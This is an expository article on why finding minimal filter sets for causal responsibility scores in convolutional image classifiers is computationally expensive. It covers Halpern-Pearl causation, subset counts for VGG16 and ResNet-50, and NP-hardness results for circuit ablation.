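# The cost of finding minimal filter sets for responsibility scores in convolutional networks

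## Filters, removal and the responsibility score

A convolutional neural network is a program that sorts images into classes such as "dalmatian" or "school bus" by passing them through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer contains filters. A filter is a small grid of learned weights that slides across the previous layer's output and gives a high value wherever the local pattern matches those weights. A filter near the input might detect vertical edges, and one near the output something like a dog's ear. The map of values that one filter produces is its channel, or feature map, so a layer with 512 filters passes 512 channels to the next layer. The final layer produces one score per class. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

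A responsibility score rates one filter's part in one prediction. The idea comes from the theory of causation, where people had worked it out for elections and broken bottles years before anyone applied it to filters. Roughly, the score depends on the smallest group of filters that includes the one in question and whose joint removal changes the prediction. The smaller the group, the higher the score. Finding the smallest group is difficult because each extra filter in the layer doubles the number of groups to search.

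### Removal, and two ways to tell whether it mattered

Removing a filter means overwriting its channel with a fixed value and running the rest of the network as before, without retraining. The value is zero unless stated otherwise. The choice of value can matter a good deal, as *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) showed for masked pixels. The other channels in the same layer don't change, because filters in a layer take their input from the previous layer, not from each other.

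Removing a filter first affects the next layer up. Every value there is a weighted sum over the channels below, passed through a simple nonlinear function, and each sum now lacks a term. The value drops if the missing term had a positive weight and rises if it had a negative one, so a channel that was zero everywhere can become active. These shifts feed into the next layer, and so on up to the class scores. In general, finding the new scores requires running the network, or at least the layers above the removal. One such run, with a chosen set of filters removed, is called an evaluation, and it is the natural unit for measuring computation in what follows.

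After running the network with filters removed, one can check whether the predicted class changes or whether the probability of that class falls. *CausAdv* (2024), a framework for detecting images altered to fool a network, removes one filter of the last convolutional layer at a time and counts it as causal if the probability falls. *SUNY* (2023), a method for mapping the image regions behind a prediction, also uses the probability as its outcome, and it accepts either filters or image regions as causes.

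Removing a filter can lower the predicted class's probability without changing the label. For example, if removing a filter takes the probability of "dalmatian" from 0.95 to 0.70, the label is still "dalmatian". A filter's single-filter effect is the fall in the predicted class's probability or score when only that filter is removed. The responsibility score depends instead on whether a removal flips the label. A flipping set for an image is a set of filters whose joint removal flips that image's label.

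A yes-or-no test on single filters is crude, and in a large layer the answer will often be "no" for nearly all of them. Grading filters therefore requires another method. *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference* (Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues, 2018) builds a causal model over a network's filters to rank them. According to *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), Debbi's 2021 method, CexCNN, gives filters degrees of responsibility, which grade a cause by how many other things would have to change before it became decisive.

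### Actual causation

The everyday test for a cause is the "but-for" test, which says that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when an event has redundant causes. If lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down, then removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire. By this test, neither caused the fire.

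In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed repairing the but-for test by letting the investigator first make a set of other changes, called the contingency. If the arsonist drops no match, the fire depends on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, states the definition as three conditions. The candidate cause and the outcome must both have happened. Changing the cause must change the outcome under some permissible contingency. The cause must also contain no unnecessary parts, so "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" is not a cause of a fire.

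Nearly all the difficulty sits in the word "permissible". Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, Suzy's gets there first, and Billy's would have broken it otherwise. If any contingency at all were allowed, one could suppose that Suzy never threw and thereby make Billy's throw a cause of the breakage, though his rock hit nothing. Halpern and Pearl's definition has gone through three versions, which differ in how they block such cases:

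- In the 2001 version, the contingency by itself must leave the outcome standing, and the outcome must still stand if one puts any of the remaining variables back to the values they really had. (Put "Billy's rock hits" back to "no", and the bottle survives Suzy's absence. Billy is cleared.)
- In the 2005 version, every part of the contingency must pass that test too, and not only the whole.
- In the 2015 version, the contingency may not change anything. It may only hold variables at their actual values while the candidate cause changes.

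Under the 2015 version, the lightning and the match together are the cause of the fire. Each is part of that cause, not a cause on its own.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), turned this all-or-nothing notion into a number. If k is the smallest number of changes that make the outcome depend on the candidate cause, its degree of responsibility is 1/(1+k). If no set of changes does this, the degree is 0. Their running example is an election with 11 voters. If the vote is 6–5, any one of the winner's six supporters could have reversed the result, so each has responsibility 1. If it is 11–0, five others would have to switch before the result depended on any one remaining supporter's vote, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter's responsibility is 1/501.

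### The score for the filters of one layer

For one convolutional layer and one image, each filter is treated as a switch that is on in the actual run and off when the filter is removed. The outcome is "the network still predicts the original class". The definition of a cause is much simpler here because no switch affects any other. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) worked out the simplified form for pixels in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*. A pixel is a cause of the label if there is a set of other pixels such that masking all or any part of the set leaves the label unchanged, but masking the whole set together with the pixel changes it. The definition no longer needs to restore other variables to their actual values, because masking one pixel does not change the others.

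A contingency for a filter f is a set W of other filters such that no subset of W is a flipping set, but W with f added is. We write k for the number of filters in the smallest such W.

W with f added is then subset-minimal, meaning that none of its proper subsets is a flipping set. Suppose some smaller flipping set T sat inside it. T cannot lie wholly within W, since nothing inside W flips the label. So T contains f, and T without f would be a contingency for f with fewer than k filters, which contradicts the choice of W. The argument also runs backwards: take any subset-minimal flipping set that contains f, leave f out, and what remains has no flipping subset, so it is a contingency. Hence

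**responsibility of f = 1/(1+k) = 1 ÷ (size of the smallest subset-minimal flipping set that contains f)**,

and 0 if f belongs to no such set. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, states the counterpart for faulty circuits: a component is a cause with a minimal contingency exactly when the two together make up a minimal diagnosis, that is, a set of suspected faults from which one can strike nothing. The 2015 version of causation leads to the same place in a single layer. There the causes are the subset-minimal flipping sets themselves, and the filters with a score above zero are the parts of causes.

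To illustrate the score, suppose a layer has four filters, A, B, C and D. The label stays the same as long as C and at least one of A and B are present, and D has no effect. Of the 16 subsets that could be removed, counting the empty one, ten flip the label: the eight that contain C, plus {A, B} and {A, B, D}. Only {C} and {A, B} are subset-minimal.

| Filter | Does removing it alone flip the label? | Smallest subset-minimal flipping set containing it | Responsibility |
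|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | {A, B} | 1/2 |
| B | no | {A, B} | 1/2 |
| C | yes | {C} | 1 |
| D | no | none | 0 |

Removing A or B alone does not change the label, so a test that removes one filter at a time would group them with D, which has no effect. The responsibility score distinguishes A and B from D, but computing it requires removing filters in pairs as well.

Without the subset-minimal condition, the score can assign responsibility to a filter that contributes nothing. If the score were one over the size of the smallest flipping set containing the filter, D would get 1/2, the same as A, because {C, D} is a flipping set, even though {C} is already one without D. Bertossi's small circuit is a similar case, in which an And-gate feeds an Or-gate and the output is wrong. Supposing the Or-gate is faulty explains the error, and so does supposing both gates are faulty. The And-gate is still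 not a cause, because its only possible contingency, the Or-gate, explains the error on its own.

### Smallest and subset-minimal

{C} and {A, B} also show the difference between "smallest" and "subset-minimal". A smallest flipping set has the fewest filters of any flipping set, and in the example that is {C}. {A, B} has twice as many filters but is still subset-minimal, because neither {A} nor {B} is a flipping set on its own. Every smallest flipping set is subset-minimal, but the converse is false. In the literature on diagnosis, the corresponding terms are "minimum" and "minimal".

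If the smallest flipping set in a layer has m filters, each of them has responsibility 1/m, and no filter in the layer can score higher. This gives only an upper bound of 1/m for the filters outside the set. Each filter has its own minimisation problem, over the subset-minimal flipping sets that contain it. A layer with 512 filters therefore poses 512 problems, although one answer will sometimes give the scores of several filters at once.

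Chockler and Halpern point out that the degree of responsibility also measures fault tolerance, since a system in which no component scores above 1/3 survives the failure of any two. Likewise, if the highest responsibility in a layer is 1/3 for a given image, removing any one or two filters from that layer does not change the image's label.

### Sets that flip the label and sets that keep it

A flipping set is necessary in the sense that removing the whole set changes the label. A set of filters is sufficient if removing every other filter leaves the label unchanged. The two kinds of set are easy to confuse because both have a notion of minimality and both yield scores of the form "one over a size".

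*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses sufficient sets, again of pixels. It defines an explanation of a label as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when the program masks all the others. A pixel's "sufficient responsibility" is one divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. The explanations found cover between 3% and 5% of the image on average, so testing one typically masks more than nine tenths of the image, whereas testing a small flipping set removes only a little.

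In the four-filter example, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, so A, B and C all have sufficient responsibility 1/2 and D has 0. C no longer scores higher than A and B, even though it is the only filter necessary for the label. This is because the score depends only on the size of the smallest sufficient set containing a filter, not on how many such sets contain it. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes the same criticism of Chockler and Halpern's degree, using an example with the same pattern. Players 1 and 3 form one coalition, players 2 and 3 form another, and all three players get 1/2 even though player 3 belongs to both. The criticism also applies to flipping sets. A filter in one subset-minimal pair and a filter in fifty such pairs both score 1/2, provided neither flips the label alone.

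Flipping sets and sufficient sets can both be read from the same table of evaluations. A set is sufficient exactly when the filters outside it do not form a flipping set. In the example, every flipping set also shares at least one filter with every sufficient set. Both {C} and {A, B}, for instance, share a filter with {A, C} and with {B, C}. This overlap depends on a property that the example has but real networks may lack.

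### Networks that are not monotone

In the four-filter layer, adding filters to a flipping set always produces another flipping set. A network with this property on a given image is monotone for that image. In the circuits in Bertossi's proposition, every superset of a diagnosis is likewise a diagnosis by construction. If a network is monotone for an image and still predicts the same class with the whole layer removed, no flipping set exists, so every filter scores 0.

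The design of a convolutional network does not guarantee monotonicity, which can easily fail. For example, in a network with two classes, cat and dog, suppose filter a adds 5 points to the cat score and filter f adds 2. Filter b adds 3 points to the dog score, which also includes 1 point that doesn't depend on the filters.

| Filters removed | Cat | Dog | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 4 | cat |
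| a | 2 | 4 | dog |
| a, b | 2 | 1 | cat |
| a, f | 0 | 4 | dog |
| a, b, f | 0 | 1 | dog |
| f | 5 | 4 | cat |
| b, f | 5 | 1 | cat |

So removing {a} flips the label, removing {a, b} does not, and removing {a, b, f} does. One filter that supports a rival class is enough to cause this, even though these scores are sums with no nonlinearity.

Whether f is a cause of the prediction "cat" depends on the version of the definition. Under the 2001 version, f is a cause with {a, b} as the contingency, because removing a and b leaves the label at "cat" and removing f as well flips it. No smaller contingency works, so k is 2 and f scores 1/3. Under the 2005 version, that contingency fails because removing only part of it, {a}, flips the label. Under the 2015 version, the candidates are the two flipping sets that contain f, {a, f} and {a, b, f}. Neither is a cause because each contains {a}, which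 is already a cause, so f scores 0.

Hopkins and Pearl raised this pattern in 2003 with an example that Halpern retells. A prisoner dies if C shoots him, or if A loads B's gun and B fires it. A loads the gun, B does not fire, and C shoots. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death because the definition allows a contingency in which B fires and C does not. Most people find that absurd. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) attributes the problem to overly liberal constraints on contingencies, and the 2005 version was introduced to tighten them.

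The responsibility formula with subset-minimal flipping sets follows the 2005 reading. Chockler and Halpern based their 2004 definition on the 2001 version, so taken literally it gives f a responsibility of 1/3. A single paper can also use both readings. Chockler and colleagues define a cause by the stricter rule for pixels, but their procedure for computing responsibility checks only that the image keeps its label under the whole mask, not under parts of it. On an image that behaves like the cat-and-dog example, the procedure would return 1/3. On monotone images the two readings agree, because a set that leaves the label unchanged cannot contain a flipping set.

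A score of 0 is less clearly the better answer for f than for the prisoner. A loaded gun that nobody fires contributes nothing to a death, whereas f adds 2 points to "cat", and removing it cuts the margin over "dog" from 3 points to 1. The stricter reading does have the advantage of giving the score a precise meaning. A score of 0 means that f belongs to no subset-minimal flipping set, though f can still affect the class scores.

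### Filters in different layers

Everything so far has relied on the fact that filters in the same layer don't affect each other, but a filter can affect those in later layers. Suppose p is an early filter, and q is a later one whose channel is zero in the actual run because p's channel suppresses it through a negative weight. Removing p makes q active, which preserves the label. Removing q alone changes nothing, since its channel is already zero. Removing both flips the label. If we count removals, {p, q} is the only set that flips the label, so both filters score 1/2.

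The full definition gives different scores if its variables are the channels' actual values. A contingency may hold q at its actual value, zero, without adding to k. With q held at zero, removing p flips the label, so k is 0 and p has responsibility 1, while q's responsibility drops to 0. The scores change in the same way in Chockler and Halpern's example of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Each has responsibility 1/2 in a crude model that records only who threw. Adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle raises Suzy's responsibility to 1 and lowers Billy's to 0.

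Chockler and Halpern have some reservations about Suzy's score of 1, because it relies on a situation in which she doesn't throw, Billy does, and his perfectly aimed rock misses. If we rule out such situations as unreasonable, her score returns to 1/2. The same doubt applies to p, since with p removed from the network, q would never stay at zero unless it were held there.

One option is to use only the on-off switches as variables, for filters in every layer. The switches are independent even where the channels are not, so the formula applies unchanged and p and q each still score 1/2. But this model doesn't record which channel produced the result in the actual run, and that record was what distinguished Suzy from Billy. The other option is to stay within one layer, where the two models agree. *CausAdv* does this with the last convolutional layer.

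## How the number of subsets grows

*CausAdv* uses the last convolutional layer of VGG16, which has 512 filters. VGG16 is an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers that Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. The most direct way to get the filters' exact scores is to remove each filter alone, then every pair, then every triple, and so on, checking the label each time.

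A filter's score is determined the first time the filter appears in a subset-minimal flipping set. If that set contains three filters, the filter's responsibility is exactly 1/3, because the search has already tried every smaller set. One search also covers the whole layer, since each test applies to every filter in the set.

The number of sets of size k in a layer of n filters is

**C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!)**,

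where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Over all sizes the total is 2^n, because each filter is either in the set or out of it. The four-filter layer had one empty set, 4 singles, 6 pairs, 4 triples and one set of four, which makes 16, or 2^4.

The counts for VGG16's last layer are shown below. The times assume 10,000 evaluations a second, and a machine ten times faster would take a tenth as long.

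| Filters in the set | Number of sets | Time at 10,000 evaluations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 130,816 | 13 seconds |
| 3 | 22,238,720 | 37 minutes |
| 4 | about 2.8 billion | 3.3 days |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10^11 | 11 months |
| 6 | 2.4 × 10^13 | 77 years |
| 10 | 3 × 10^20 | about a billion years |
| any number | 1.3 × 10^154 | 4 × 10^142 years |

Going from size k to size k + 1 multiplies the number of subsets by (n − k)/(k + 1). Here that factor is about 255 from singles to pairs, 127 from triples to fours, and still 50 from nines to tens. A search that takes about an hour when removing three filters is enough to flip the label would probably take longer than a human lifetime when six are needed.

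The sweep can skip any set in the table that contains a flipping set it has already found, because the larger set can't be subset-minimal. This saves little when flipping sets are rare. If exactly one filter flips the label by itself, dropping it from the search leaves 22,108,415 of the 22,238,720 triples. A filter with a settled score below 1 has to stay in the search, because it may be part of the minimal set that determines another filter's score.

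Excluding silent filters at the start is a better way to shorten the search. A silent filter's channel is already zero everywhere for the image, so overwriting it with zero changes nothing and the filter scores 0. But even if half the layer were silent, testing every set of ten among the other 256 filters would take nearly 900,000 years.

### Wider layers and whole networks

With the set size fixed, the number of subsets grows as a power of the number of filters. Doubling the filters multiplies the number of pairs by about 4, triples by about 8 and sets of ten by about a thousand. With no limit on size, the time needed to check every subset grows exponentially with the number of filters. Chockler and colleagues observe the same for subsets of an image's pixels.

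VGG16 has 4,224 filters in its 13 convolutional layers. These form 8.9 million pairs and 12.6 billion triples, and searching all the sets of four would take 42 years.

Later networks have more filters. ResNet-50, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, has 22,720, or 26,560 counting the four convolutions on its shortcuts, the connections that add a block's input to its output. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a 2022 design that researchers still use, has 41,184. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) lists 18 blocks in this network, with widths from 96 to 768 channels. According to *Slimmable ConvNeXt* (2026), each block has three convolutions, and the middle one is four times as wide as the other two. The total also includes the layers between the stages.

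ConvNeXt-Tiny has about ten times as many filters to search as VGG16, even though it is only about a fifth the size by the usual measure, the number of weights (28.6 million against 138.4 million).

| Filters searched | Number | Pairs | Triples | Time for the triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, last layer | 512 | 130,816 | 22 million | 37 minutes |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, last layer | 768 | 294,528 | 75 million | 2 hours |
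| ResNet-50, last layer | 2,048 | 2.1 million | 1.4 billion | 40 hours |
| VGG16, all layers | 4,224 | 8.9 million | 12.6 billion | 15 days |
| ResNet-50, all layers | 22,720 | 258 million | 2.0 trillion | 6 years |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, all layers | 41,184 | 848 million | 11.6 trillion | 37 years |

Shortcuts also complicate what "removal" means. Zeroing a channel in the output of a block's last convolution still leaves the values that the shortcut adds to it. Silencing the channel completely requires zeroing it after the addition. The number of sets is the same either way, but different sets may flip the prediction.

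### Making each evaluation cheaper

A naive search mostly repeats the same computation. Removing a filter from the last convolutional layer does not affect the layers before it, so a program can compute that layer's 512 channels once and cache them. For each set of filters, the program zeroes the chosen channels in the cached copy and runs only the layers that follow.

In VGG16, the last convolutional layer is followed by a pooling step, which shrinks each channel, and three fully connected layers with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs. He and colleagues count 15.3 billion multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each) for the whole network. The three fully connected layers account for about 0.12 billion, so caching cuts the arithmetic by a factor of roughly 120.

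The first fully connected layer begins with a weighted sum, and each filter's part of that sum doesn't depend on the other filters. The program can therefore compute the 512 parts once and subtract those of the removed filters, which reduces the computation by another factor of about six.

If the 10,000 evaluations a second were runs of the whole network, and caching gave its full 120-fold speedup, the sets of three would take 18 seconds, the sets of four 38 minutes and the sets of five 2.7 days. The search could then cover the sets of five in the roughly three days that the sets of four take without caching, a gain of one filter. The sets of ten would still take 8 million years, or a little over one million with the subtraction trick.

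The saving is larger in ResNet-50, because only an average over each channel and a single fully connected layer follow the last convolutional block. These two steps take about 2 million multiply-adds, compared with 3.8 billion for the whole network. The class scores are also sums over the channels, which makes it possible to avoid testing some of the subsets.

Caching is less effective for searches across layers. The program can reuse only the results computed before the earliest removed filter, so caching saves almost no computation when a set includes a filter from the first layer. Only 1.5% of VGG16's 8.9 million filter pairs lie wholly in the last layer, where caching saves the most.

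Batching means running many sets through the network together, which keeps a graphics processor busy and avoids reloading the weights for each set. Chockler and colleagues use it in their search over pixels. Their program splits an image into four parts, which gives 15 combinations to test, and all usually fit in one batch. They keep the number of parts small, since ten parts would give 1,023 combinations and twenty would give more than a million.

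More hardware helps in the same way as batching. When Simonyan and Zisserman split their training batches across four graphics processors, training ran 3.75 times faster. Splitting a search over filter sets should work at least as well, because no evaluation depends on the result of another. But a billion machines, each running 10,000 evaluations a second, would still need a year to evaluate every set of ten filters in one layer.

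All of these savings divide the bill by a fixed number. The next set size multiplies it by 50 or 100 again.

### Many images

A flipping set is specific to one image. The channels have different values for the next image, so the program has to rebuild the cache and start the search again. The computation needed to score a collection is therefore the computation for one image times the number of images.

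In *CausAdv*, Debbi measured the effect of removing each of the 512 filters on its own for 1,000 reference images (one per ImageNet class), 6,000 ordinary ImageNet images, and nine versions of those 6,000 altered by different attacks. That makes 61,000 images and about 31 million single removals, which would take 52 minutes at the assumed rate. Testing all pairs on the same images would take nine days, and all triples more than four years. Testing all sets of four, at 3.3 days per image, would take about 550 years.

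### Proving a high score and proving a low one

So far the count assumes that we want every score exactly. If a lower bound will do, the work can be tiny.

If a set of ten filters is a subset-minimal flipping set, each of the ten has responsibility at least 1/10. A filter's score can be higher, since it may also belong to a smaller such set that nobody has found yet.

Checking the claim takes one evaluation for the set itself and one for each of its non-empty proper subsets. That makes 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 evaluations, which take a tenth of a second. If we know that the network is monotone for the image, 11 evaluations are enough, one for the full set and one for each of the ten sets that leave out a single filter. If none of these sets of nine flips the label, no smaller subset can. In the monotone case, a lower bound on one filter's score takes only two evaluations. The full set must flip the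 label and the set without that filter must not, which makes the other nine filters a contingency.

One can't skip the subset check to save time, because a flipping set may carry passengers, as {C, D} did in the four-filter layer.

Now take the opposite claim, that a certain filter has responsibility *at most* 1/10. This is a claim about every set of up to nine filters that includes it, and there are about 1.1 × 10^17 of those. At the same 10,000 evaluations a second, going through them takes about 350,000 years, against a tenth of a second for the lower bound. One good guess can settle a lower bound, but no single set can settle an upper one. (Complexity theory has a precise version of this contrast.)

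A sweep that stops early therefore gives only a range for each unsettled filter's score. After the triples, any filter that hasn't appeared in a subset-minimal flipping set scores at most 1/4. Checking the sets of four takes another 3.3 days and lowers that upper bound to 1/5, and checking the sets of five takes another 11 months and lowers it to 1/6. If a guess has already produced a subset-minimal flipping set of seven that contains the filter, the filter's score is also at least 1/7.

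A score of 0 is the hardest to prove by search, because every set that includes the filter must be ruled out. A layer of 512 filters has 2^511 such sets, half of all its subsets. Silent filters don't need this search, nor do filters in a layer whose structure gives the answer some other way. For an active filter in a network we know nothing else about, the search only gradually lowers the upper bound on the score.

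Among filters with a positive score, those with backups take the longest to evaluate. Suppose five filters in the layer all respond to a dog's ear, and any one of them is enough to keep the label "dalmatian". The label flips only when all five are removed, so each scores 1/5. Removing only some of them leaves the label unchanged and gives no sign that the search is close. The search spends 3.3 days on the smaller sets and then up to 11 months finding the right five. A filter with no backup flips the label when removed alone, so the search finds it in the first twentieth of a second.

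Importance and the lack of a backup are different properties in real networks too. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) distinguishes a channel's relevance to the task from how easily other channels can replace it. Its small trial on ConvNeXt-Tiny compared criteria for choosing which channels to prune (permanently delete). The best local criterion beat the best one based on class labels in all three runs, though the two properties were less clearly separated there than in older networks. Because pruning concerns a network's accuracy over many images, we can't infer from the trial how large flipping sets are for any one prediction.

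We can't find this out by removing single filters either. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, *CausAdv* found more than 100 filters with a single-filter effect of zero in 8,997 of 10,000 unaltered images. Some of those filters may be silent, which we can easily check by looking at their channels. Any that are active could be irrelevant to the prediction, like D in the four-filter layer, or have backups, like A and B.

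## What complexity theory proves about the search

A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. A list of 512 names has 512! possible orders, a number with 1,167 digits, yet a computer can sort it with about 4,000 comparisons because each comparison rules out many orders at once. The search for a smallest flipping set might have a similar shortcut, and nobody has proved that it doesn't. But researchers have proved that a shortcut that worked for every network would also solve thousands of other problems in scheduling, logic and circuit design, for which people have been seeking one since the 1970s.

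Computer scientists usually call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right hint. One example is whether a layer has a flipping set of at most ten filters. The hint is the set itself, and checking it takes one evaluation. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers expect that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, whether or not it belongs to NP.

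The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, Σ₂ᵖ, lies above NP. Its problems involve deciding whether some choice works against every challenge of a certain kind. Even when the right choice is given, checking it means searching for a challenge that defeats it.

One common way around hardness is to rely on some quantity k, such as the size of the set, staying small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for k if some method solves it in time that is a fixed power of the input size multiplied by a factor that depends only on k. The sweep through singles, pairs and triples is not such a method, because its time grows roughly like n^k. If a problem is W[1]-hard for k, almost certainly no such method exists. Another common way is to accept an answer close to the best one. A problem is inapproximable if no polynomial-time method can guarantee even that.

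### Causes and responsibility

In 2002, Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved that, under the 2001 definition of actual causation, deciding whether one thing caused another is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general and NP-complete in binary models, where every variable has only two values. The 2005 version of the definition has a stricter test for contingencies, which makes the problem harder. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern proved in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) that it is complete for D₂ᵖ, a class they introduced for the purpose. A D₂ᵖ problem combines two Σ₂ᵖ questions, one whose answer must be "yes" and one whose answer must be "no". For causation, the first is whether some contingency passes the test for the candidate cause, and the second is whether any contingency passes it for a smaller part of that cause.

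The 2015 version is a level lower. Its contingencies only hold variables at their actual values, so one run of the model is enough to check a proposed contingency. The question combines an NP part (some contingency works) with a coNP part (none works for a smaller cause). The class coNP contains questions whose "no" answers are easy to confirm.

Chockler and Halpern showed that, under the 2001 version, one can compute the degree of responsibility by asking a number of Σ₂ᵖ questions that grows only with the logarithm of the model's size, and that the problem is complete for the class this defines. In *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman proved, first for Boolean circuits, that NP questions are enough in binary models. The logarithm comes from binary search. In a layer of 512 filters, k has 512 possible values or doesn't exist, so ten questions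 like "is k at most 255?" are enough to determine a filter's score. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues found that the complexity of responsibility also changes under the 2005 version.

The on-off switches of one layer form a simple binary model that shows where the difference in complexity comes from. Under the 2001 version, a filter f needs a set W such that removing W keeps the label and removing W together with f flips it. Checking a proposed W takes two evaluations, so the question is in NP. The 2005 version also requires that removing any subset of W keeps the label. A W of ten filters has 1,024 subsets, so the question is now in Σ₂ᵖ. On a monotone image the two versions agree, so the 2005 question is also in NP.

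These class memberships only set an upper bound on the difficulty. Proving that a problem is hard takes a reduction, which turns any instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one. A fast method for the new problem would then also solve the known hard problem.

### Changing a network's inputs

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses reductions to compare how hard it is to explain the decisions of different kinds of model. The models take a row of zeros and ones and answer yes or no. A perceptron answers yes if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. A multilayer perceptron has further layers of weighted sums between the inputs and the answer, and applies the ReLU function to each sum, which replaces negative values with zero.

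| Question about one decision | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer inputs fix the answer, whatever the others are? | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of inputs fix the answer? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the open inputs give a "yes"? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

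(#P is the counting counterpart of NP.) The first row asks for the smallest change and the second for the smallest sufficient reason.

For a perceptron, sorting is enough to find the smallest set of inputs whose change flips the output. Changing an input moves the weighted sum by a known amount, and these amounts add up. If the inputs are ranked by how far each would move the sum towards the other output, no k inputs can move it further than the top k. Changing inputs in that order until the output flips therefore gives a smallest set.

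With layers in between, they no longer add up, and Barceló and colleagues prove hardness by a reduction from vertex cover, an NP-complete problem. In a building where each corridor joins two junctions, the problem is to decide whether k guards standing at junctions can watch every corridor from at least one end. The reduction turns the floor plan into a network as follows.

1. Each junction becomes an input, with 1 for a guard and 0 for no guard.
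2. Each corridor becomes a condition, "a guard at this end or a guard at that end", and the whole formula requires all the conditions at once.
3. ReLU units compute the formula. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) is "not x", and ReLU(x + y − 1) is "x and y", since it equals 1 only if both are 1. "Or" follows from these two, because "x or y" means the same as "not (not x and not y)".
4. The starting input is all zeros. With no guards the formula is false, so the network answers "no".

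Changing at most k of the network's inputs can turn its answer into "yes" exactly when k guards are enough. Constructing the network takes polynomial time, so a fast method for finding the smallest change would also place guards optimally in any building.

### Removing neurons inside the network

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) takes the same approach to a network's internal parts. It classifies questions about circuits, which are subsets of the neurons in a multilayer perceptron.

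Finding a smallest flipping set corresponds to the circuit ablation problem, which is to find at most a given number u of neurons whose removal changes a network's output on one given input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, and that it remains so under clamping, where the removed neurons are set to a chosen value instead of zero. Picking a better replacement value may make the scores more meaningful, but it doesn't make the general problem easier.

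Circuit ablation stays W[1]-hard even when parameterized by the size of the removed set, the number of layers, the numbers of input and output neurons, and the largest weight and bias together. So the search can be infeasible in a wide network even if all six are small. Depth still has some effect. Barceló and colleagues show that finding the smallest change of inputs is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights have few digits and a certain hierarchy of complexity classes doesn't collapse. But the problem is already NP-hard with a few layers.

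Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out all five kinds of approximation they consider for ablation. Two of the five would limit how much larger the set is than the smallest one, either to within some constant factor or to as little as the user asks, with closer results taking more time. The other three are probabilistic, and one of them would allow a fast method to be wrong on a small number of inputs.

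Some questions about circuits are easier than the matching questions about inputs. Finding a small sufficient circuit for one input is NP-complete, whereas finding a small sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The circuit problem is easier because a sufficient circuit only has to work with the other neurons set to zero, which takes one evaluation to check. A sufficient reason has to hold for every possible value of the other inputs.

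An easy relaxation is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which keeps the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal changes it, but may also contain useless neurons. If removing a whole layer of 512 filters changes the label, binary search can find such a circuit in the layer with nine evaluations. With the filters in any order, the search finds one where removing all the filters before it keeps the label, but removing that filter too changes it. If that filter is the 200th, the 199 before it form a contingency on a monotone image, so its responsibility is at least 1/200, though it may be much higher.

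### Why low scores are harder to prove

A flipping set of seven filters is a short proof that the smallest flipping set has at most seven. To prove that no set of up to nine filters flips the label, we have to solve a case of the problem that Adolfi and colleagues call circuit robustness. The problem is to decide whether the output stays the same when any k or fewer neurons are removed from a group H. If H is one layer, a "yes" for k = 9 means that no filter in that layer scores above 1/10.

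Circuit robustness is coNP-complete. One set of neurons is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but some true claims have no short proof unless NP = coNP, which few people expect. This is a stronger limitation than a slow search, because even someone who already knows that the highest score in a layer is 1/10 may have no quick way to prove it to anyone else.

The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of H, since one can try all of H's subsets. This is practical if a researcher has narrowed H down to 20 neurons, which have about a million subsets, but not if H contains 512 neurons, which have about 10^154.

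Confirming a score of 0 is similarly hard. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines when a system can drop an input without ever changing its decisions. If a circuit computes the decisions from yes-or-no inputs that can occur in any combination, checking that one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete, even with only two possible decisions. If some combinations can't occur, there may be several sets of inputs to keep, and choosing one within a given size limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

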